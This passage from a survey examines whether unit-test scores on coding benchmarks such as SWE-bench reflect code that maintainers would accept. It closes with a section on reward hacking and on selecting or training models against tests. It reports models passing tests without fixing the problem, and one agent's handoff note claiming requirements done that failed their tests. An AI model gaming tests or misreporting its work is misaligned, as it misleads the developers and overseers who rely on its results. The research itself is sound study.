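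The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

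The projects' usual automatic checks were not available, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any. That made the review more lenient than a real one.

Maintainers can disagree about whether a patch is good enough. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. On average they rated these patches 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over minor problems. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with acceptable patches on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

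After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks but wrote a patch the maintainers would accept on only about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers thus accepted roughly 40% of the models' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

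The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points, so there is still a gap for these patches.

The gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 23.3 for Sphinx to 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so pytest's high figure may reflect one person's standards. Many of the rejected patches were close to acceptable. When METR counted as accepted every passing patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way there, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8.

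### Why the maintainers rejected patches

METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Some patches did not properly fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose, ignored the project's standards, or had other code quality problems. A few rejections had no recorded reason.

Only the rejections for code quality count directly against the second premise. A patch that passes the tests without fixing the problem is a false pass, which counts against the first. The 24-point gap includes both kinds of failure, so poor code quality accounts for only part of it.

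The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem. The number of acceptable patches barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 improved mainly because patches that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

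METR's time-horizon estimates suggest that these differences can change a ranking. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
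| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 has the second-longest time horizon based on the tests, but only ties with the oldest model based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. METR is confident only that horizons based on the tests are much longer than those based on the maintainers' decisions, so GPT-5's lower rank could be partly noise.

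### What the METR study leaves open

Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

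The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this with 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks, and found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid fix. But it did not choose these patches at random. Aggarwal and Hu's experiments with loosened tests suggest that SWE-bench Verified rejects a fair number of valid patches. If so, the true gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

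The study grew out of a smaller one, METR's *Research Update* (2025), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. Claude passed the human developers' tests on 38% of attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 attempts and judged that none could be merged without more work. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four had inadequate tests of their own, and three had problems with documentation.

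The human solutions to these tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with 17 in the later study. METR estimated that the four passing patches needed an average of 26 minutes of repairs, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had taken the original developers. So a patch that a maintainer would refuse can still save a lot of time.

### Requirements from code review

Some of what reviewers ask for is easy to test. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library that checks data. A contributor wanted to let users leave certain extra fields out of the library's output. The first version did this but changed a format that other people's programs relied on. A reviewer pointed this out and suggested an optional setting instead. One test can check that the fields are gone, and another that programs written for the old format still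 work.

He and colleagues used language models to find requests like this in review comments. An AI agent then planted a bug in another project where the same requirement made sense. Each task has one set of tests for the bug and another for the reviewer's requirement, which the researchers call a constraint. In one task, a library for handling tables must raise an error when it can't save a certain type of data, and the constraint is that the error message must name that type.

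Every task comes with two reference repairs to show that the two sets of tests measure different things. One repair fixes the bug but breaks the constraint, and the other fixes the bug and satisfies the constraint. The benchmark has 303 tasks from 75 Python projects. The table shows the results when the models' instructions included the constraint.

| Model | Repairs that passed the functional tests | Of these, repairs that also met the constraint | Share that broke it |
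|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 53.6% |
| All four | 644 | 423 | 34.3% |

Even when the instructions stated the constraint, 221 of the 644 passing repairs broke it, compared with about half when the instructions left it out. Stating the constraint raised the number of repairs that both passed the tests and met it from 360 to 423, but it also lowered every model's pass rate on the functional tests, by 0.7 to 9.9 points. He and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement may have steered models away from a simpler repair that would have worked, but they don't treat this as settled because they ran only one attempt per task in each condition.

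SWE-Gate includes only tasks where a natural repair could pass the functional tests and still break the requirement. This makes violations more likely, so the 34.3% is not an estimate of how often passing code breaks such requirements in ordinary work. Code that breaks a requirement stated in the instructions also arguably doesn't do what the task asks, so SWE-Gate is partly a study of incomplete tests. It does show that tests aimed only at the reported bug miss things that reviewers ask for, and that models often miss them too, even when the instructions include them.

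The models did worst on requirements that reach beyond the immediate bug. When a constraint required them to cover a wider range of cases, the three stronger models met it in 46% to 63% of their passing repairs, compared with 74% to 82% when they had to distinguish a missing value from an empty one.

### Instructions about how to write the code

Users often tell a model how to write code as well as what the code should do. *SWE-IF* (2025), first circulated as Vibe Checker, measures how well models follow such instructions. It defines 30 instructions about things like style, documentation and error handling, each with a program that checks whether the code complies. It adds these instructions to tasks from BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench and tests 31 models on them.

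They then compared the results with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena's coding leaderboard, which draws on more than 800,000 votes. For each model they computed

score = α × IF + (1 − α) × Func

where Func is pass@1 on the original tasks, IF is the share of tasks on which the model obeyed one added instruction, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. With α at 0 the score depends only on the unit tests, and with α at 1 it depends only on following instructions.

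A mix of unit-test and instruction-following scores matched the votes clearly better than either score alone. On the BigCodeBench tasks, the best weight on instruction-following was 40% by Pearson correlation and 70% by rank correlation. Instruction-following alone matched the votes better than the unit tests alone on these tasks, with a rank correlation more than 0.1 higher. But on LiveCodeBench's contest problems, the unit tests alone did clearly better than instruction-following alone.

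The researchers tried every weight from 0 to 1 on the same models, so the best mixture was bound to do at least as well as each of its parts. The clear margin by which it beat them is more informative, but the researchers did not test the chosen weights on new models.

The weights also don't measure how much voters care about each quality, because scores vary more on some qualities than on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite were 3.5 points apart on BigCodeBench's unit tests and nearly 12 points apart on following instructions. Instruction following therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the difference between their combined scores, even with a weight of 40%.

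The voters on Chatbot Arena also never saw the added instructions. Models that follow them may just be better at other things voters like, such as clear explanations. The result is good evidence that something beyond unit tests helps predict votes on everyday programming tasks. Instruction following is a plausible cause, but a correlation across models can't establish that.

Following several instructions at once is much harder than following one. On the BigCodeBench tasks, Claude Opus 4 followed a single instruction 89% of the time, but followed all of a set of five only 47% of the time. It followed each instruction in those sets about 86% of the time, and 0.86 to the fifth power is 0.47, so the failures are about as frequent as they would be if errors were independent. Extra instructions also made the code less likely to work, and on average across the models, this loss grew with each instruction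 added.

### Working code that isn't secure

Security flaws are especially easy to miss because an insecure program can work perfectly for anyone who uses it as intended. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had 11 models write web application backends, which run on a server and handle users' requests. There were 392 tasks, one for each combination of 28 applications and 14 programming frameworks.

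Vero and colleagues first ran functional tests on the programs, then attacked them with exploits that security experts had written. The exploits included attempts to reach restricted files and to run the attacker's own commands on the server. Vero and colleagues chose exploits over static analysers, which look for flaws without running the code, because analysers raise false alarms, miss whole classes of flaws and don't support every language. A successful exploit proves that a program is insecure, so the benchmark can't understate security. It can overstate security, because a program that withstands the exploits may still have flaws that nobody tried to exploit.

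On average, the exploits succeeded against more than half of each model's working programs. OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs for about 60% of tasks, the most of any model. The highest score for programs that both worked and were secure was only 35%, from o3-mini.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested coding agents on 186 feature requests from real projects. For each request, the project's developers had once written an insecure version of the feature and later fixed it. The agent received a description of the feature that didn't mention its particular security risks. The researchers then ran the project's functional tests (67 per task on average) and separate security tests (3.5 per task on average). They revised any security test that was tied too closely to the developers' solution.

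These are the results for four models with SWE-agent, a program that lets a model explore a project, edit files and run commands.

| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% |

Claude 4 Sonnet led Gemini 3 Pro by 20 points on the functional tests, but the two differed by only two tasks once security counted. A developer who cared about security and chose by pass rate would have overestimated the difference between them.

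One of Claude 4 Sonnet's insecure answers was a function for the web framework Django that checks a password against a stored hash. If the password is missing or unusable, Django's own code still runs a fake check that takes about as long as a real one. Claude's function returned the right answer immediately, so an attacker could compare response times to work out which usernames exist. The function passed ordinary functional tests because they check the answer, not how long it takes.

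Almost 80% of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions were insecure, but this doesn't show that it was worse than human programmers. Zhao and colleagues chose only features that people had first written insecurely, so the original human versions would score 100% on the functional tests and zero on security. These are deliberately hard cases, and the rate of insecure solutions in ordinary code is probably lower.

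Warnings about security helped only a little. When the researchers told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, 14.5% of solutions both worked and were secure, and 50.0% worked. As in SWE-Gate and *SWE-IF*, adding requirements made the code somewhat less likely to work.

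Nearly everyone would prefer the secure version of a program if they knew about the flaw in the other, but people often miss such flaws. *Do LLMs Understand Code Preference?* compared human and model judgements on 1,364 pairs of programs. People were most accurate at judging correctness. They did worse than the models on efficiency and security, even though each task took 23 minutes of human time. People who vote on code may therefore miss many of the same flaws that functional tests miss, which could explain part of any close agreement between a leaderboard of votes and a set of unit tests.

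### How much of this could become a test

Defenders of test-based scoring can make a good case that these studies show a need for more tests rather than different judges. SWE-Gate, *SWE-IF* and BaxBench all run programs to measure something beyond basic function.

FrontierCode extends this approach the furthest. It runs each project's own build and style checks, and can limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. It also runs the model's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail. When a task has many valid solutions, a language model adjusts the reference tests to match details such as the function names in the patch, so that fewer correct patches fail. Lu and colleagues also use a language model to grade the patch's readability and fit with the project's conventions against written criteria.

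Creating tests of acceptability takes a lot of human work. More than 20 maintainers created the 150 tasks in the first version, spending over 40 hours on each, or more than 6,000 hours in total. They decided which faults should rule a patch out, tried to cheat their own criteria, and wrote alternative solutions to check that the criteria weren't too strict. Running the finished checks takes little effort, but they apply only to those tasks, so they save much less human work than ordinary unit tests do.

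Scores on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) are well below those on SWE-bench. The best result was 45.5%, from Claude Opus 5.5, followed by 42.8% from GPT-6 Astra. Higher standards of quality explain only part of the difference, because the benchmark also has harder tasks and gives a patch zero if it breaks any essential requirement.

Some qualities of code are still hard to test. *SWE-IF* gives the examples of maintainability, elegant algorithms and good design of the functions that other programs will call. He et al. left out requests about naming and documentation, along with any that were too vague to verify. A program can check that a name follows the project's format and that a function has a description, but it can less easily check whether the name tells the reader what the thing is for or whether the description would help a newcomer.

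Maintainability is difficult to test because it depends on changes that nobody has made yet. Someone could test for the `LOG_WARNING` problem by making the function write to a file, running the program, and checking that every line of the warning ends up there. But they would first have to think of that change, and a project that lasts for years will go through many that nobody foresaw.

A fixed test cannot match every reviewer, since the maintainers in METR's study turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Standards may also shift as AI agents write and review more of the code. METR said in 2025 that documentation and readability might matter less to agents than to people, but thought this somewhat unlikely because both seem useful to anyone working on a growing project.

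## Whether benchmark tasks resemble the work developers bring

The third premise is that a model that does well on a benchmark also does well on what developers ask of it. Benchmark scores apply to other work only if this is true, no matter how well the benchmark grades its own tasks. It could be true because the tasks are alike, or because different tasks require the same skills. The tasks differ a good deal, so the premise depends mainly on shared skills.

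### What people ask for

Every task in HumanEval and BigCodeBench is to write a single Python function. Copilot Arena's users worked in 103 programming languages, on code such as web page components, server code and machine-learning pipelines. Every request came with existing code, and most were to fill a gap in the middle of a file. Only 18% of the requests were algorithm problems, the type most like HumanEval's tasks.

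Chi and colleagues also compared how much text a model receives with each request.

| Source of requests | Programming languages | Median length (characters) | 95th percentile (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1 | 400 | 900 |
| BigCodeBench | 1 | 1,100 | 1,900 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1 | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding requests | at least 17 | 1,400 | 7,800 |
| Copilot Arena | 103 | 1,600 | 18,000 |

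A typical BigCodeBench task is about two thirds as long as a typical Copilot Arena request, but the difference is much larger among the longest ones. One Copilot Arena request in twenty had more than 18,000 characters of context, over nine times the equivalent figure for BigCodeBench. A model handling such a request has to find the relevant parts of a long file.

BigCodeArena's users brought yet another mix of work. Zhuo and colleagues found no clear boundaries when they grouped the requests automatically, so four of them read half of the prompts and settled on six topics. Web design accounted for 36.1%, problem solving for 22.8% and games for 16.0%. The rest was scientific computing, creative coding and diagrams. HumanEval has no tasks like building a web page or a game. BigCodeBench's numerical libraries cover some of the scientific work.

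The site partly determined this mix, since most of its eight execution environments exist to display web pages, games or diagrams. Its ranking also uses only votes on work over several turns, whereas HumanEval and BigCodeBench give the model one request and grade one answer. Still, algorithms and problem solving make up around a fifth of requests on two very different platforms, which suggests that HumanEval represents a real but fairly small part of what people want.

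### How people word their requests

SWE-bench's tasks come from real projects, but they are GitHub issues, which people write for strangers who need the details. People usually write more casually to a coding agent. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They took the first request from each of 5,851 sessions and kept the 718 that were written by a person and asked for new code or debugging.

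They then recorded what information each request contained. A bug report might describe the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the problem, and the software environment. A feature request might describe the feature and the reason for wanting it. Either could also include details such as a link or a date.

Requests that included only the problem or feature, sometimes with additional details, made up 88% of the SWE-chat sample but 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Users described the desired behaviour in 5% of their bug reports, compared with 74% of bug reports in the benchmarks. Users gave a reason for 9% of their feature requests, while 96% of feature requests in the benchmarks included one.

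The 88% covers only requests that people typed, but agents also receive requests written by language models. Kim and colleagues removed 542 of these, nearly all of them plans from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If all 542 were detailed, sparse requests would make up only about half of the combined total. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of how people write, but it makes agents seem to have less information than they do.

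Many of the things developers ask a coding agent for have no counterpart in these benchmarks. Only 1,589 of the opening requests, or 27%, were for new code or debugging, though some of the other sessions probably got to such a request later. Even among the 718, 59% were bug fixes, compared with 86% of SWE-bench Verified.

The kind of task a benchmark uses matters for its scores because models seem to be better at some kinds of work than others. Islam, Ali and colleagues, in *VibeSWEBench*, tested agents on several stages of a project, with feedback along the way. The best set-up succeeded on 36.11% of bug repairs but only 2.56% of projects built from scratch.

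### The same task with less information

To find out how much wording affects success, Kim and colleagues made several versions of each benchmark task. GPT-5.4 did most of the work, in three steps:

1. It classified the task as a bug fix or a feature request.
2. It assigned each sentence of the description to one of the kinds of information, without rewriting anything.
3. It rephrased the text as a casual instruction, leaving code, error messages and file names unchanged.

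The researchers could then include or leave out each kind of information. This required tasks that had every kind to begin with, and only 302 of the 1,229 did. For another 101 bug fixes, they took the missing details of the software environment from the benchmark's own files. They compared the judgements of another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with those of two people on 100 samples, then used it to check the results. They dropped 22 tasks, which left 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

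The main test used one version of each task, chosen so that the mix of information matched SWE-chat. A Django task, for example, became a one-line request to add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command. The code, the tests and the reference solution stayed the same. Each model attempted every task three times, and the table shows the average share it solved.

| Model | Original description (%) | Realistic request (%) | Change (points) |
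|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 |

Every model did worse, by 6.4 points on average. The fall was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for features (3.7 points).

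Casual wording explained little of the drop in scores. Changing only the style, while keeping all the information, produced no statistically significant differences. For bug fixes, removing the additional details, the environment and the steps to reproduce the problem lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total, but then removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0. For feature requests, removing the reason lowered scores by 3.4 points.

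Part of the 6.4-point fall may be false fails, because the tests still require what the original description specified, even where the short request does not specify it. The fall may therefore exaggerate how much benchmarks overstate models' usefulness, although Kim and colleagues do call the original scores optimistic. The importance of the desired behaviour is equally consistent with false fails and with the agents doing worse work. Distinguishing the two would require showing the failed patches to people who had made the short requests.

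The study also gave its agents no way to ask what the user meant, and it included none of the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Stronger models may be better at working out the missing details from the code, so the fall could be smaller for them.

### Assignments inside a simulated company

At work, details missing from a request are often known to a colleague or recorded in an old chat. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark of 101 assignments, each in a different real project, that places an agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handoff note. It has to find the requirements by questioning colleagues and reading workplace records, resolve any conflicts in what it learns, and then write the code. Private tests grade the result.

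Of the eleven models tested, the two leaders were Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 63.8% of the fail-to-pass tests, and GPT-6 Astra, which passed 62.9%. These tests fail before the work is done and should pass afterwards. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a news report on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven assignments and GPT-6 Astra completed eight, in both cases fewer than 8% of the total. No other model completed more than one.

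The scoring rule alone could produce most of the gap between 63% and 8%. If an assignment had six tests and the agent had an independent 63% chance of passing each, it would pass all six about 6% of the time (0.63⁶). Tests for the same assignment often fail together, which narrows the gap for a given number of tests, but large assignments can have many tests. The gap is therefore weak evidence that agents have particular difficulty finishing.

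SWE-bench has the same all-or-nothing rule, so the completion rate is the fairer figure to compare with its scores. That makes the difference very large, since the top score on SWE-bench Verified had already reached 95%. But the assignments are also much bigger than SWE-bench's tasks. KIberblick reports that their reference solutions add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of production code in 60 files. The SWE-bench tasks in RealSWE needed changes to an average of 134 lines in four files.

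One experiment helps separate the difficulty of finding the requirements from the size of the work. When GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received the full requirements at the start, their share of passed tests rose by about 16 points, so finding the requirements had been a real obstacle. They still completed no more assignments than before, though the strict rule that every test must pass may hide some of the benefit here too. An agent that passes each test 79% of the time, close to GPT-6 Astra's rate with the full requirements, would pass all of 20 independent tests less than 1% of the time.

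A closer analysis of Claude Opus 5.5 found problems at every stage. The agent sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% involved a requirement the agent knew.

Xuan also reports that 31% of the requirements the agent listed as done in its handoff note failed their tests. HumanEval, BigCodeBench and SWE-bench don't grade a model's description of its work, but for an assignment of several thousand lines, that description may be most of what a person reads.

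SWE-CoWork simulates colleagues with a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and does not compare them with real ones. Real colleagues might volunteer information that the simulated ones do not, or take days to reply.

### Private code and work that is hard to score

All the projects in SWE-bench are public, and a company's own code may have conventions that no model has seen. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which is separate from *RealSWE*, uses ten tasks from private codebases licensed from companies. The tasks include billing, calculating taxes and moving customers between systems. The best result was 38.8%, from Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code. With 640 attempts split over eight set-ups, that is probably 31 successes in 80 attempts. Eight attempts per task give a good estimate of the success rate on those ten tasks, but ten tasks are a very small sample of company work.

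Other parts of the job don't produce code that a unit test can check. *sudo L7* (2026) tests whether agents can act like staff engineers, senior engineers who are given responsibility for an area instead of a well-defined problem. More than half of the criteria for passing concern something other than functional correctness, and nearly every task has at least one such criterion. An agent can write working code and still fail for not mentioning a risk or for overstating one claim. The strongest agents pass about half of their attempts.

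Progress on this kind of work may not match progress on coding tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that improvement sped up on several measures, apparently when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to verify, because reinforcement learning needs answers that are easy to check. If so, a rising pass rate will exaggerate how much a model has improved at a developer's job as a whole. The analysis doesn't test for this difference, since most of its measures concern programming and mathematics.

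### Whether narrow tasks can still rank models

Defenders of narrow benchmarks can reply that the tasks don't need to resemble developers' work. If writing a correct Python function and fixing a web page depend on the same general skill, the model that is better at one will usually be better at the other, even if its scores on the two are far apart.

This is well supported for programming languages. Chi and colleagues split Copilot Arena's votes into two parts in four different ways. For each split, they looked for pairs of models whose win rate changed by more than 16.6 percentage points between the parts. Overall win rates were fairly close to 50%, so a change that large is normally enough to reverse the winner.

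| Votes compared | Pairs with a large change, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Web and server code v algorithm problems | 14 |
| Longest fifth of contexts v shortest fifth | 8 |
| Filling a gap v continuing from the end | 7 |
| Other languages v Python | 3 |

Using only Python therefore makes a benchmark little worse at ranking models. The kind of task matters more. Llama 3.1 70B did much better against four other models on web and server code than on algorithm problems, while the larger Llama 3.1 405B did much worse against four models and better against one. Qwen-2.5-Coder, which had done far better on BigCodeBench than in the votes, did worse against other models on web and server code, on long contexts and outside Python, and did not improve in any category.

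Some of these changes are due to chance. If the votes were spread evenly over the pairs, each fifth of the context lengths would have about 52 votes per pair, and roughly four of the 45 pairs would show a large change even if context length made no difference. Chance also affects the comparison of task types, because algorithm problems were only 18% of the data. But it would have to produce many more large changes than this to account for all 14 pairs, so task type probably has a real effect.

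BigCodeArena's results suggest more overlap between skills. Its ranking stayed much the same when Zhuo and colleagues counted only comparisons in the same programming language. OpenAI's o3-mini did well in most of the environments, from web frameworks to games. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 2.0 Pro's top win rate in Rust, though some of these categories contain few conversations.

In *RealSWE*, the seven models ranked in nearly the same order on the original and realistic versions, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The first model and the last three kept their places. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth to second, past Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kim and colleagues found that its gain relative to Qwen3.7 Plus was statistically significant, but this is one pair picked out of 21 possible pairs, and the two models finished only half a point apart. The original scores of all three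 were within one point of one another, so their original order was already unreliable. This is also an easy test of the shared-skills reply, because only the descriptions changed.

Harder tests rank the very best models similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead SWE-CoWork by more than 20 points on the share of tests passed, and the same two came first and second on FrontierCode 2.0. But neither benchmark is narrow, and HumanEval is too saturated to have distinguished these two models from the rest.

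Two benchmarks can test the same skill and still differ in what else they require. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in *RealSWE*, where the agent gets one message and has nobody to ask. In SWE-CoWork, according to KIberblick, it typically sent its colleagues no messages and learned just under 2% of the requirements they held.

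## What happens when models are selected or trained on the tests

A correlation between passing tests and being good code applies to the answers a model ordinarily writes. It can weaken when someone keeps only the answers that pass, or trains the model to write more of them. Suppose one answer in a thousand is useless but passes because it is tailored to the tests. Such answers are too rare to affect the correlation much. But on a task the model can't solve, they may be the only ones that pass. A search for a passing answer will then return one of them, and training the model to pass will make them more common.

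### A definition of reward hacking

Researchers call the extreme form of this problem reward hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it by comparison with a base policy, π₀, which is the system's behaviour before optimisation. Let R be the true reward, which nobody can measure directly, and R̃ the proxy. For code, R could be how much a developer would value an answer, and R̃ the test result. J(π, R) is the average reward R that a policy π earns, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of R and R̃ under the base policy. The proxy is r-correlated if

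E₀[ (R̃ − J(π₀, R̃))/σ̃ × (R − J(π₀, R))/σ ] = r, with r > 0

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, but the average E₀ covers only what the base policy does. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for R̃ has

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R)

The proxy was correlated with the true reward before optimisation, but optimising the proxy reduced the true reward below its starting level.

This definition is strict. It doesn't count a model as reward hacking if training raises its pass rate by 30 points and the share of its answers that developers would accept by 5. The model's score is still misleading, which is a problem for a leaderboard.

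One of their examples is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. Cars trained to raise it learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The penalty for commuting time became about 25 times as large. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the original correlation could not be used to predict what would happen if they did.

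Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely did. Despite the factor 1/r, a weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee. The result supports penalising a model during training for drifting from its starting behaviour, as RLEF does.

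One study tested a penalty on drift in a chat model trained against a small reward model, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. Without the penalty, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. The best penalty prevented this drop but raised the true reward only slightly, to 16.9. None of the study's five environments used unit tests, and how much drift is safe for code remains an empirical question.

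### Choosing among many samples

Selection is easier to analyse than training because the model stays the same. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, every right sample passes, and a wrong sample passes with probability f. A passing sample is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 5% of wrong answers pass the tests (f = 0.05). On an easier task, where 20% of the model's answers are right (p = 0.2), a batch of 1,000 samples contains about 200 right answers and 40 false passes, so 83% of the passing answers are right. On a harder task, where only 1% are right (p = 0.01), the batch contains about 10 right answers and 50 false passes, so only 17% of the answers that pass the same tests are right.

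Drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but a passing answer is no more likely to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of submitting a right answer when someone draws N samples and picks one of the passing ones at random. If every right answer passes, it is

p/s × [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s = p + (1 − p)f

The table applies this to the harder task, with p = 0.01 and f = 0.05.

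| Samples drawn | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 17% |

The middle column is what pass@k would be if the tests were perfect.

Selection still helps here, since 17% is much better than 1%. As long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones, choosing a passing answer to a task can't be worse on average than choosing an answer at random, so this isn't reward hacking in Laidlaw's sense. But a passing answer can be worse than no answer. If a hidden bug does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, a passing answer is worth using only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). For c = 4 that threshold is 80%, which the easier task just meets and the harder one falls far below.

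Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on HumanEval. They drew at least 200 answers per task from models of varying strength, selected those that passed HumanEval's own tests, and counted an answer as correct if it also passed HumanEval+'s much larger set of tests. Weaker models' passing answers were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not match a single answer from GPT-4o, because their passing answers were right less often than GPT-4o's answers were.

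If a false pass does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models examined, even when computing was free. More attempts did harm because the models solved the easy tasks almost at once, so a solution that first passed after many failures tended to belong to a hard task, where the chance of a right answer was low. The false passes also followed instructions about naming, comments and length less well than the right answers did.

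Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would weaken it. The rate of false passes rose much more slowly with extra attempts for the Code Llama models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

Iyengar found that on HumanEval+, MBPP+ (a similar set of short Python tasks) and the contest problems of CodeContests, a stronger model's wrong answers are more likely to pass. This is compatible with the earlier result because a stronger model can make far fewer mistakes. If a weak model has p = 0.2 and f = 0.05, 17% of its passing answers are wrong. If a strong one has p = 0.8 and f = 0.2, its wrong answers pass four times as often, but only 5% of its passing answers are wrong. The value of f therefore depends on the model as well as the tests, and someone who measures it on one model can't safely reuse it for another.

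False passes do little harm when a developer generates a few samples and keeps one that passes good tests. Iyengar shows that they lower the chance of submitting a right answer by at most N times f, where N is the number of samples and f is the share of wrong answers the tests accept. With five samples and tests that accept 1% of wrong answers, the chance falls by at most five percentage points.

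### Optimising against the tests

Training can do more harm than selection because it changes what the model writes, and so changes how likely a wrong answer is to pass. It can also change things the tests don't measure. *PreciseCoder* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-4B to repair faulty programs using GRPO and a reward based only on unit tests. At first the model edited more lines as it passed more tests. Once the pass rate levelled off, the edits kept growing at intervals, and their average size went from 3.94 lines to 8.28.

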